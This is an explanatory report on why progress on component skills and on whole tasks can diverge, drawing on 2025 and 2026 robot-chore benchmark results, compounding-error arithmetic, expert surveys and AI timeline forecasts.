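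That average fits a chore with eight conditions, with the robot meeting 67 of a total of 80 across ten attempts. An attempt that meets seven of the eight scores 0.875 but still counts as a failure. The nine failed attempts missed 13 conditions in total, or about one and a half each.

If each condition held 84% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold in about 24% of attempts. At that rate, one success in ten attempts could occur by chance, so a robot can earn a high q-score and rarely finish even if its failures are unrelated. This calculation doesn't show how often the robot would finish if its skills failed independently, because putting away one item takes several skills and the researchers did not score those separately.

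### Results in 2025 and 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge organizers ranked the leading teams on starting layouts that the teams had never seen. The 2025 results below come from the organizers' *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 results come from the official leaderboard as quoted by He, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. Their team, IF1001, came second.

| Entry | Chores | Q-score | Full-task success |
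|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first: Robot Learning Collective | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, second: Comet | 50 | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026, first: The North Star | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, second: IF1001 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, third: Cyber | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, sixth: XYRobot | 100 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A Huawei entry also called The North Star came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%. Five of the 18 entries that year never completed a chore.

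The 2026 challenge kept the 50 chores from 2025, added 50 new ones, and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. On public layouts, IF1001 completed 38.1% of attempts at the old chores and 43.8% at the new ones. The new chores were a little easier for it, but they explain little of the improvement.

Small gains in each skill could explain a large gain in completing whole chores. Ma and colleagues counted about 24 skills in the average recording of the 2025 chores. If a chore had 24 equally hard skills that failed independently, a robot that succeeded at each skill 91.7% of the time would finish the chore in 12.4% of its attempts. Raising its success rate on each skill to 97.0% would let it finish 48.2%.

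The real success rates for each skill are probably lower than these, because chores vary in length and the short ones are easier to finish. Also, a skill that works on the second try counts as a success here. Like the Remote Labor Index, the challenge scores only whole tasks, so its results can't show what improved.

Longer training of an older design produced a smaller gain. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the new entry, which came ninth, from the team that won in 2025. The team trained one VLA, based on π0.5, on all 100 chores and fixed several faults in its earlier version. The team's q-score on the 2025 chores rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

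### Some chores always work and others never do

He and colleagues ran their system 30 times on each chore, using the public layouts. It picked up the trash and stored the honey every time, but met none of the goal conditions when cleaning a trumpet. In other chores it made progress but never finished. When picking up toys, for example, it met just under half of the conditions on average and completed none of the 30 attempts.

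It also made the microwave popcorn in 29 of 30 attempts. In Ma and colleagues' tests, π0.5 opened the microwave for this chore in only 9.0% of attempts. The new system washed a baseball cap in 22 of 30 attempts, while π0.5 had met none of the goal conditions for that chore. Better models and training could fix at least some of the weak skills of 2025-style models.

The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, called A²-MEAS, had a similar spread on the public layouts. It completed 11 chores in all ten attempts and 12 chores in none. Similar-sounding chores could have very different results:

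| Chore | Completed attempts out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Cook hot dogs | 10 |
| Cook bacon | 2 |
| Install a modem | 10 |
| Install a scanner | 3 |

A²-MEAS met some of the conditions in ten of the 12 chores it never completed, which suggests that robots rarely fail at every part of a chore.

Results also vary from run to run on the same layout. When He and colleagues took the best result for each layout from all their earlier runs, which used different versions of the system, full-task success rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) prohibits teams from submitting results chosen this way, because taking the best of many runs raises the score even if the robot is no better. For example, a robot with a 41% chance of success on each of three independent tries would succeed at least once about 79% of the time. But the 79.5% figure shows that the system could complete most of the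 layouts, though not consistently.

Public scores can also overstate a system's ability. A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of attempts on the public layouts and 32.05% on the hidden ones. Its developers blame a memory limit in the official test, which forced them to replace the 27-billion-parameter model that directs the robot with one of 2 billion. That can't be the main reason, because their action model's score fell almost as far without any directing model, from 40.6% to 30.95%.

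A more likely reason is that they had chosen an action model and settings for each chore and assembled the public results from several batches of tests. IF1001, by contrast, scored about the same on the public layouts (40.9%) and the hidden ones (41.2%).

### What the second-place system added

IF1001 and colleagues first tried VLAs based on π0.5, then saw a large improvement when they switched to Nvidia's Cosmos 3. Cosmos 3 is a world action model, which predicts the next few camera images together with the robot's movements. They then made several changes to help the system work out which part of a chore it was in, which was the difficulty in Wei and colleagues' popcorn example.

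**Visual history.** The model receives the current camera images and two earlier sets from the previous two seconds.

The researchers cut each recording into 5 to 15 stages of equal length. A separate network predicts the current stage from recent images, and the main model receives this estimate of progress as an extra input. In a test on one chore, giving the model the wrong stage made its movements less like a person's, and the effect was largest when the robot was in the final stage.

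**Adapters for groups of chores.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. Seventeen of the chores start in the same kitchen, so the first camera image does not show which of them the robot should do. The researchers sorted the 100 chores into 17 groups so that no two chores in a group start in the same room, and trained one adapter for each group.

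Four more adapters handle picking up, placing, opening and closing. Each learned from clips of its skill taken from many chores. For three of them, the clips start early enough to include the small pushes and turns just before the skill, so the adapter was also trained to get into position. During a chore, another network predicts which skill comes next, and a program switches in the matching adapter.

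The team tested successive versions on the public layouts:

| Version | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all 100 chores | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| Group adapters, with the stage guessed from elapsed time | 0.480 | 25.2% |
| Group adapters, with the stage estimated from images | 0.494 | 26.9% |
| Best version for each chore, plus skill adapters | 0.581 | 38.1% |
| Final system | 0.613 | 40.9% |

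Estimating the stage from images instead of elapsed time added only 1.7 points. The largest gain came when the team both chose the best version for each chore and added the skill adapters, so the table doesn't show how much the adapters contributed. The team had no time to test the system without visual history.

On 60 chores, the system's successful attempts took an average of 275 seconds of simulated time, or 211 seconds with a method that speeds up the planned movements. The people who recorded the demonstrations took 313 seconds, so slowness did not hold the system back.

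### Why attempts still fail

Larchenko and colleagues watched recordings of their robot attempting ten chores and noted the cause of each failure, as they had done for their 2025 entry. Full-task success on these chores rose from 20% to 36%, and the mix of failures changed.

Doing things in the wrong order caused 13.0 failures in 2025 and 6.7 in 2026 (when a failure had several causes, the researchers divided it among those causes). Much of the 2025 problem came from the training data. Many recordings continued after the person had finished the chore, and the robot learned from this extra footage to stop too early. In 2026 the researchers cut the extra footage and divided chores into stages based on their actual steps instead of stages of equal length.

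Falls dropped from 7.2 to 4.5, and the robot no longer got stuck. But clumsy grasps and placements caused about 30 failures in both years, and made up roughly half of all failures by 2026. The researchers suggest this is partly because more attempts now last long enough to reach the difficult movements.

These labels can't fully separate weak skills from bad handoffs between them, since either could make a grasp look clumsy in a video. But some failures clearly involved the handoffs. When boxing up books, the system correctly identified the stage but sometimes reached for the books before it had put the box in place.

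### General models in control

A different approach puts a general-purpose AI model in charge of the robot. Tool-using systems had already done well on the tabletop tasks in *LADDER*. Larchenko and colleagues tried two versions of the approach on household chores, both using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In the first version, their VLA controlled the robot while a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched the cameras. If the robot made no progress, Sol described a way to recover, and Astra briefly took over before handing control back to the VLA. The researchers couldn't attribute any gain to this setup. In eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, the combined system scored zero, as the VLA did alone. Each of these chores needs a precise step that the VLA can't do, and Astra handed control back before that step.

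In the second version, Astra controlled the robot from start to finish, after practising the chore in the simulator. The practice followed a fixed routine:

1. Astra listed the hard parts of the chore, such as a particular grasp or a door.
2. It saved the scene just before one of these parts, tried the part, and checked which goal conditions held.
3. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with two or three human recordings, changed what was different, restored the scene and tried again.
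4. Once the part worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements.
5. After practising the parts, it did the whole chore from a fresh start and wrote instructions for later copies of itself.

The model's weights never changed. Everything it learned was in its notes and the record of its conversation, which grew to between 29 and 395 megabytes per chore. In the test, a fresh copy of the model started each attempt from that record and could not save scenes or see the goal conditions.

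Astra gave commands such as "move the gripper here," and an ordinary program worked out the joint movements. A tool that used the depth camera supplied exact positions. The researchers say improving these tools mattered more than rewording the prompts. In an early version, Astra estimated positions from the image and missed grasps by centimeters.

On 14 chores, Astra averaged a q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. At installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the VLA scored 0.10. The researchers had practised 27 chores and kept the ones where Astra did better in their trials or the VLA scored about zero. The gap would therefore be smaller on chores chosen at random. They also ran the test themselves, on public layouts.

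Astra's practice carried over to new layouts about half the time. In the last two days before the deadline, the researchers moved it to unfamiliar layouts 17 times and let it use only its notes on the first attempt. It succeeded 8 times.

The routine addresses both problems that limit long tasks. Repeating a hard part improves the skill, and starting from the scene just before that part gives Astra practice with the handoff. The researchers did not test the routine with either feature removed. Astra usually failed because its control was imprecise. It had trouble with pouring, sometimes knocked things over, and could get caught in a loop when a chore looked finished but was not.

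The method is also slow and expensive. A typical attempt took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times as long as the events would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars. By comparison, running the VLA cost about 30 cents per attempt, or $300 for all 1,000 test attempts.

Other groups have put general models in charge of the same robot. He and colleagues summarize three of these systems:

| System | Test | Full-task success | Q-score or similar |
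|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with notes prepared from human recordings | All 100 chores, one attempt each | 37% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 choosing between π0.5 and a motion planner | 6 chores, ten attempts each | 43.3% | 0.658 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with vision tools and instructions written by people | 10 chores, five attempts each | not given | 0.445 |

The first is the most comparable with the leaderboard because it covers every chore. Its 37% comes from only 100 attempts and could easily be off by nine points, so it may be as good as IF1001's 41.2%. The researchers did not train its model on robot data, but preparation and one standard attempt took a total of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per chore.

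### Planning, position or grip?

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined where systems fail when an orchestrator directs a trained VLA. The tests used RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The VLA succeeded at 80% of single tasks, but the full system completed 19 of 100 attempts at 20 longer tasks, each made of 2 to 15 subtasks.

Wang and colleagues call this gap surprisingly large, but multiplying the subtasks' success rates could explain it. If each subtask succeeded 80% of the time, a chain of seven would succeed 21% of the time and a chain of eight 17%. The comparison is rough, since the orchestrator can retry and the single tasks differ from the subtasks.

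Their review of the failures is more informative. For each of the 81 failed attempts, they looked for the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. They used three runs of an AI model to suggest causes, and people checked the suggestions. When three reviewers labeled 30 of the failures independently, they all agreed on 26.

| Earliest unrecovered error | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Planning, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of progress | 17 |
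| Driving to the wrong place or stopping in a bad position | 21 |
| Grasping, placing or other handling | 43 |

The researchers then kept the VLA fixed and added help for each kind of failure in turn. Written guides based on recorded demonstrations, together with a memory of earlier camera images, raised success from 19% to 29%. Correcting the robot's position before it used its arms raised success to 40%, and also correcting the position of its hand raised it to 47%. In a second test with new kitchens and starting layouts, the full system succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the original.

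The position correction resembles the check that Rui and colleagues proposed but had not tested. Before a grasp, the system measures the distance to the target and decides whether the arm can reach it. If not, the robot moves closer or plans a new route. Removing only the measurement lowered success from 47% to 36%. Adding the whole correction reduced failures caused by a poor approach or position from 11 to 1. This is good evidence that some of the failures came from handoffs and that a robot can fix them during a task, without a simulator to reset the scene.

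A better VLA may achieve the same result without this help. Xiaomi Robotics 1, which controls the robot by itself, completed 45% in the second test, close to the full system's 49%.

Wang and colleagues also tried their additions on five BEHAVIOR chores, using a VLA trained on data from that benchmark. Success rose from 14% to 37%. Five chores are too few to compare with the leaderboard, because success varies so much between chores.

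### Trials with real robots

Wang and colleagues tested two tasks on a real robot with a moving base and two arms. The original system completed 5 of 20 attempts, and the version with their additions completed 13. With so few attempts, the better system's true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* includes a larger set of trials in five household settings. A robot attempted 12 tabletop tasks 20 times each, including storing things, preparing food and using tools. The researchers' own model completed 57.92% of attempts without the larger AI model that directs it in simulation, while π0.5 completed 26.67%. Attempts in which a person took over counted as failures.

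Each of these tasks is much shorter than a BEHAVIOR chore, and the robot does not have to drive from room to room. If a chore consisted of just two such tasks, each with a 57.92% success rate and independent failures, the baseline success rate for the whole chore would be about 34%.

The same researchers tested whether a robot could recover from mistakes while making pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. They concentrated on two steps in which the robot handles the paper filter. When the robot tried again after a failure, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that uses the record of what the robot had just done raised these successes to 94 and 82.

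The robot usually retried by repeating roughly what had failed, and the added network changed the next attempt. The difference would be large in a whole chore. If the first try at a step failed half the time, a retry that works 14% of the time would raise the step's success rate from 50% to 57%, while one that works 94% of the time would raise it to 97%. The trials measured recovery at two steps, not how often the robot made a whole cup of coffee without help.

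### What a simulated home leaves out

The BEHAVIOR teams knew the chores in advance and had 200 recordings of each. Larchenko and colleagues' VLA receives a learned code for each of the 100 chores instead of an instruction, so nobody can ask it to do any other chore. IF1001's system does read instructions, but its networks for estimating progress also need an input identifying which of the 100 chores the robot is doing.

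The homes are familiar too. A test changes where the robot and the objects start, and even a modest change can make a trained robot fail. Larchenko and colleagues' VLA scored 0.757 on cooking bacon in 2025 and zero in 2026. In 7 of the 10 test layouts for 2026, the bacon tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimeters below its position in the training recordings. A person who can cook bacon would hardly notice the difference. The new position can't be the whole explanation, though, since the VLA also scored zero on the other three layouts.

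In the challenge, the simulation also pauses while the robot's software computes its next movement. The software may take an average of one second per simulator step, and each simulated second has 30 steps, so an attempt can take up to 30 times as long as real time. The limit for the longest chore is nearly 11 hours. Astra's attempts took 17 times as long as real time, which the rules allow, but in a real kitchen, water would boil over and food would burn during pauses that long.

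Practice is also easier in a simulator. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), cooperating AI agents got 128 practice attempts at each of six BEHAVIOR chores before the test. Astra could restore a saved scene whenever a grasp went wrong. A robot in someone's home would have to clean up after each failed attempt, and it could not restore a broken plate or a sliced onion.

The q-score depends only on the goal conditions at the end of the attempt. The challenge also records how far the robot and its hands travel and how long it takes, but uses these measures only to break ties. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the fridge loses no points unless the lamp is part of the goal.

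## What does this evidence mean for forecasts of AI capabilities?

Most AI benchmarks test one component skill at a time, but the jobs that forecasters care about need many skills in sequence. A forecast based on component scores can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, for example about a task with 20 steps.

### Twenty steps and nineteen handoffs

An AI system that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover, completes 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it completes about 82%. A benchmark of single steps would show this improvement as a gain of nine percentage points.

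Component scores can therefore level off while whole tasks improve quickly. If the error rate on each step halves every year, single-step accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.8%, while full-task success rises from 12% to 36%, 60% and 78%. A forecaster who watched only single-step accuracy might conclude that progress was nearly over.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an AI that does each step well will also connect the steps reliably. A 20-step task has 19 handoffs between them. If each handoff works only 90% of the time, the 82% success rate falls to 11%. The table gives full-task success rates for other combinations.

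| Success rate of each step | Handoffs work 90% of the time | Handoffs work 99% of the time | Handoffs always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 99% | 11% | 68% | 82% |
| 100% | 14% | 83% | 100% |

If each handoff succeeds 90% of the time, even perfect steps can't raise the success rate above 14%. Real handoffs can be much worse. The simulated robot arm succeeded at its skills 98.0% of the time from a clean start, but only 14.2% of the time from the states its previous skills had left. Handoffs can also reduce success very little, as with GPT-5.5 on chained software workflows. A component score of 98% is compatible with either large or small losses from handoffs.

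### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer used the same arithmetic in a 1993 theory of production, the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of the work on every task to determine a product's value. One badly done task therefore lowers the value of the work on all the others, and two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

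The model also implies that improving a weak step raises full-task success most when the other steps are already reliable. Suppose one step in 20 works half the time. If the other 19 each work 90% of the time, raising the weak one to 99% lifts full-task success from about 7% to 13%. If the other 19 each work 99% of the time, the same improvement lifts it from about 41% to 82%. A weak skill can therefore hold back a job for years, while improvements to other skills seem to achieve little, and then improving the weak skill can raise the success rate abruptly.

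Retries weaken the O-ring argument. A step that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Retrying helps only if someone can tell the good result from the bad ones and a failed try does no lasting damage, so the O-ring argument should apply most strongly to work that is hard to check or undo.

Slow steps create a similar limit. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to AI progress. It argues that if many bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speedup of the parts that AI can do would speed up the whole only a little. The whole would become about twice as fast if those parts made up half the work, but nine times as fast if they made up 90% and 50 times as fast if they made up 99%.

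### Tasks and jobs in expert surveys

AI researchers have given very different dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 of them the same about every occupation.

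| Machines can do better and more cheaply | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

It is odd that researchers expect AI to take decades longer to do every job than to do every task, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The difference also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If researchers took "task" to mean a single piece of work, the extra decades could be their estimate of how long it will take AI to combine the pieces. But nobody asked them about combining tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference.

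They suggest that the wording may be responsible. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. But when they asked for a job that would be among the last to be automatable, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, which fits poorly with that explanation.

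People may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to in both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes the estimate for occupations as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment."

Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. People who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a combined estimate 17 years away, while those who estimated the chance for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The 69-year difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to combine skills.

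A newer survey covers jobs and tasks together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that experts made in April and May 2026 for a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

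This is far earlier than 2116, but the definition leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each job. It also counts tasks individually, so a system could qualify without being able to carry a project from one task to the next. The two surveys therefore can't show whether experts have become more optimistic about AI's ability to combine skills.

The public makes a similar distinction. In a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. These beliefs are consistent, because making one such discovery requires a much narrower range of skills than doing most of a job.

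### Adding time between the benchmark and the job

Some forecasters directly estimate the gap between doing well on a benchmark and being able to do a job. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, was published in April 2025 with two methods for predicting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

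Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, call one method "benchmarks and gaps." They first predict when AI will match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score. They then list what the benchmark leaves out and estimate how many months each gap will take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. These are the median estimates from Lifland and from professional forecasters at FutureSearch:

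| Gap | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large programs | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague goals, without tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning the work of a particular company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheaper and faster than people | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

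The estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, though the median of the total would be higher because each estimate includes a small chance of a very long delay. The simulation then shortens the wait as AI begins to speed up research.

The method accounts for combining skills better than a simple list of skills would, because each milestone includes all the earlier ones. To close the fourth gap, an AI must handle connected projects, very large programs, vague goals and month-long tasks all at once, not just separately.

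The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the number of months. Lifland gave connected projects only 1.4 months, reasoning that an AI that can do very long tasks probably already has most of the skills. That assumes the skills transfer, which the experiments on robots and small language models often contradicted. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for task length and for cost and speed than for the other gaps.

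Vague goals account for more of the disagreement than any other gap. Lifland thought that an AI able to do long tasks with clear feedback would not find vague ones much harder, since long tasks contain many vague parts. But Lifland admitted being repeatedly surprised by fast progress on "easy-to-evaluate, nicely factorable benchmark tasks" that had less effect on real work than expected. FutureSearch's forecasters allowed three times as long as Lifland for AI to close this gap. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains why they expect later dates, notes that a team of agents must also work out "how to put the final answer back together."

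The list may be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so "more 'gaps' are discovered once the original gaps have been passed." The row for anything else is meant to cover these gaps, but nobody can check its size in advance. After a revision in May 2025, Lifland's median for this method moved from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

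### Extending the time-horizon trend

The other method in *Timelines Forecast* extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can do the longest tasks in the job. It adds no separate time for combining skills. Long tasks already contain handoffs, so any trouble AI systems have with handoffs should already be slowing the trend.

This is reasonable as long as future handoffs resemble those in METR's tasks, but the forecasters doubted they would. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six months on real work, but about ten years on METR's kind of task. Part of that difference comes from comparing AI with the best people instead of ordinary professionals. His 80% range for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years.

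The forecast depends heavily on the required horizon. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose a longer one. If the horizon starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes at 80% reliability and doubles every four and a half months, AI would reach Jurkovic's figure in late 2028 and Lifland's in early 2031. Their full simulations gave earlier dates, mainly because they allowed progress to speed up.

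By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They could not say what time horizon an AI would need to automate a programmer's job, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

That measure covers whole jobs, so using it doesn't require guessing how tasks add up. But it doesn't show whether AI can combine the work itself, because an engineer may be assigning pieces to AI agents, noticing which results are wrong and fitting the rest together. The speedup could therefore grow for some time without any AI system learning to combine the work.

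A single time horizon also hides differences between skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Since they were growing about as fast, this gap put them roughly two years behind. METR expected the date of automation to depend on "the last skills to be automated," as the O-ring model implies.

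### Two forecasts from one day

On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different forecasts of AI capabilities. Both forecasts depend on how well AI can combine skills, though neither group frames the disagreement that way.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks." They also expect AI's effects on society to be limited more by the pace of human and organizational change than by AI's capabilities.

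Their main evidence about capabilities comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote.

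The run records suggest that the agents had many of the skills they needed. They proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Their own reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent. Their failure to change plans after finding problems suggests difficulty combining skills, although poor judgment at a single step would produce much the same behavior.

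The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also point out that they are known for a particular position in this debate. They call their findings tentative and don't claim that the limitation is permanent. In the title of their essay, they write that agents can't *yet* do this work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the opposing forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027," unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Once it arrives, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

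Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

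Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what a 1.7-fold speedup means. If progress came from a fixed list of jobs done one after another, AI would have to speed up at least 41% of the work to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and at least 90% to make it ten times as fast. The 1.7-fold speedup is therefore strong evidence that AI does useful research work, but it doesn't show that AI can do the rest of the work or connect the pieces without people.

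Accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't settle who is right about when AI will reach human level. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what the scores would mean for real work.

### What the last year's progress supports

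Between 2025 and 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, and the winning success rate in the BEHAVIOR Challenge rose nearly fourfold. Whatever mix of weak individual skills and trouble combining them was holding AI systems back, they overcame much of it within about a year.

The Remote Labor Index also counts against a simple version of the chasm, because agents improved very quickly on it even though people, not programs, judge its projects. But a freelance project comes with a client's brief, while a research question doesn't specify what a good answer would look like. Progress on work that is hard to specify may be just as fast but start from a lower level. The test with unpublished papers has been run only once, so it can't yet show whether the chasm is growing, but the researchers plan to repeat it.

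Experts have tended to expect too little in the short run. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The same experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, as METR has reported, it would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

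Optimistic forecasts are harder to support when they require high reliability. One way to project a success rate without exceeding 100% is to extend the trend in the odds, which are the successes divided by the failures. For the research tasks that OpenAI gave its agents, the odds rose from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October, a rate of about sixfold per year. If that rate continued, agents would complete 84% of these tasks in October 2027 and 97% a year later, but would not reach 99% until the middle of 2029. This projection uses only two data points, and progress may speed up, but it shows that a system can improve quickly and still be unreliable for years.

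How much this matters depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If checking the result takes half an hour and the person redoes the failures from scratch, the work takes an average of 2.1 hours, 29% less than without the agent. If checking takes two hours, the average is 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At a success rate of 92%, the agent saves time in both cases.

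The forecast for 2027 is therefore most plausible for work that is easy to check and repeat, which includes much of programming. It is least plausible for work where mistakes stay hidden or where a failed attempt can't be undone, as in a real kitchen. An AI company could have very fast research in some areas and ordinary progress in others, a possibility that AI as Normal Technology also raises.

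Cost can also keep AI from being used for a job it is able to do. The general AI models that controlled robots well were expensive to run, and some were very slow. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so these costs may only delay a use by months or a few years.

### What to ask of a benchmark

Before extending a benchmark's trend to a job, a forecaster can ask:

- Does the score cover whole tasks or parts? If the score covers parts, the forecaster needs to know how many of them the job requires in a row.
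- Did anyone test the parts on the same items, under the same conditions and with the same scoring rules as the whole? If not, a forecaster can't tell weak skills from bad joins, and the two may improve at different rates.
- Where does each step begin? A skill that always starts from a clean state has never faced a handoff.
- Who decides what to do next, the system or the instructions?
- Could the system have practised these combinations? Two hundred recordings of the same chore make a test very different from a first day at work.
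- Can the system check its work and try again, and will it be able to on the job? A worker may get only one try.
- What did each attempt cost, how long did it take, and did the researchers report a typical run or the best of many?
- How reliable does the job need the system to be? A 50% success rate may be enough for drafts that someone will read anyway. For a 20-step job that must succeed 95% of the time, each step, including the handoff after it, has to work about 99.7% of the time, and a benchmark with a few hundred items can barely measure that.
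- Could the test be too hard or too short to be fair? *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks can understate what AI can do as well as overstate it, partly because researchers run them on small budgets. An agent that fails in an hour may succeed in a week.
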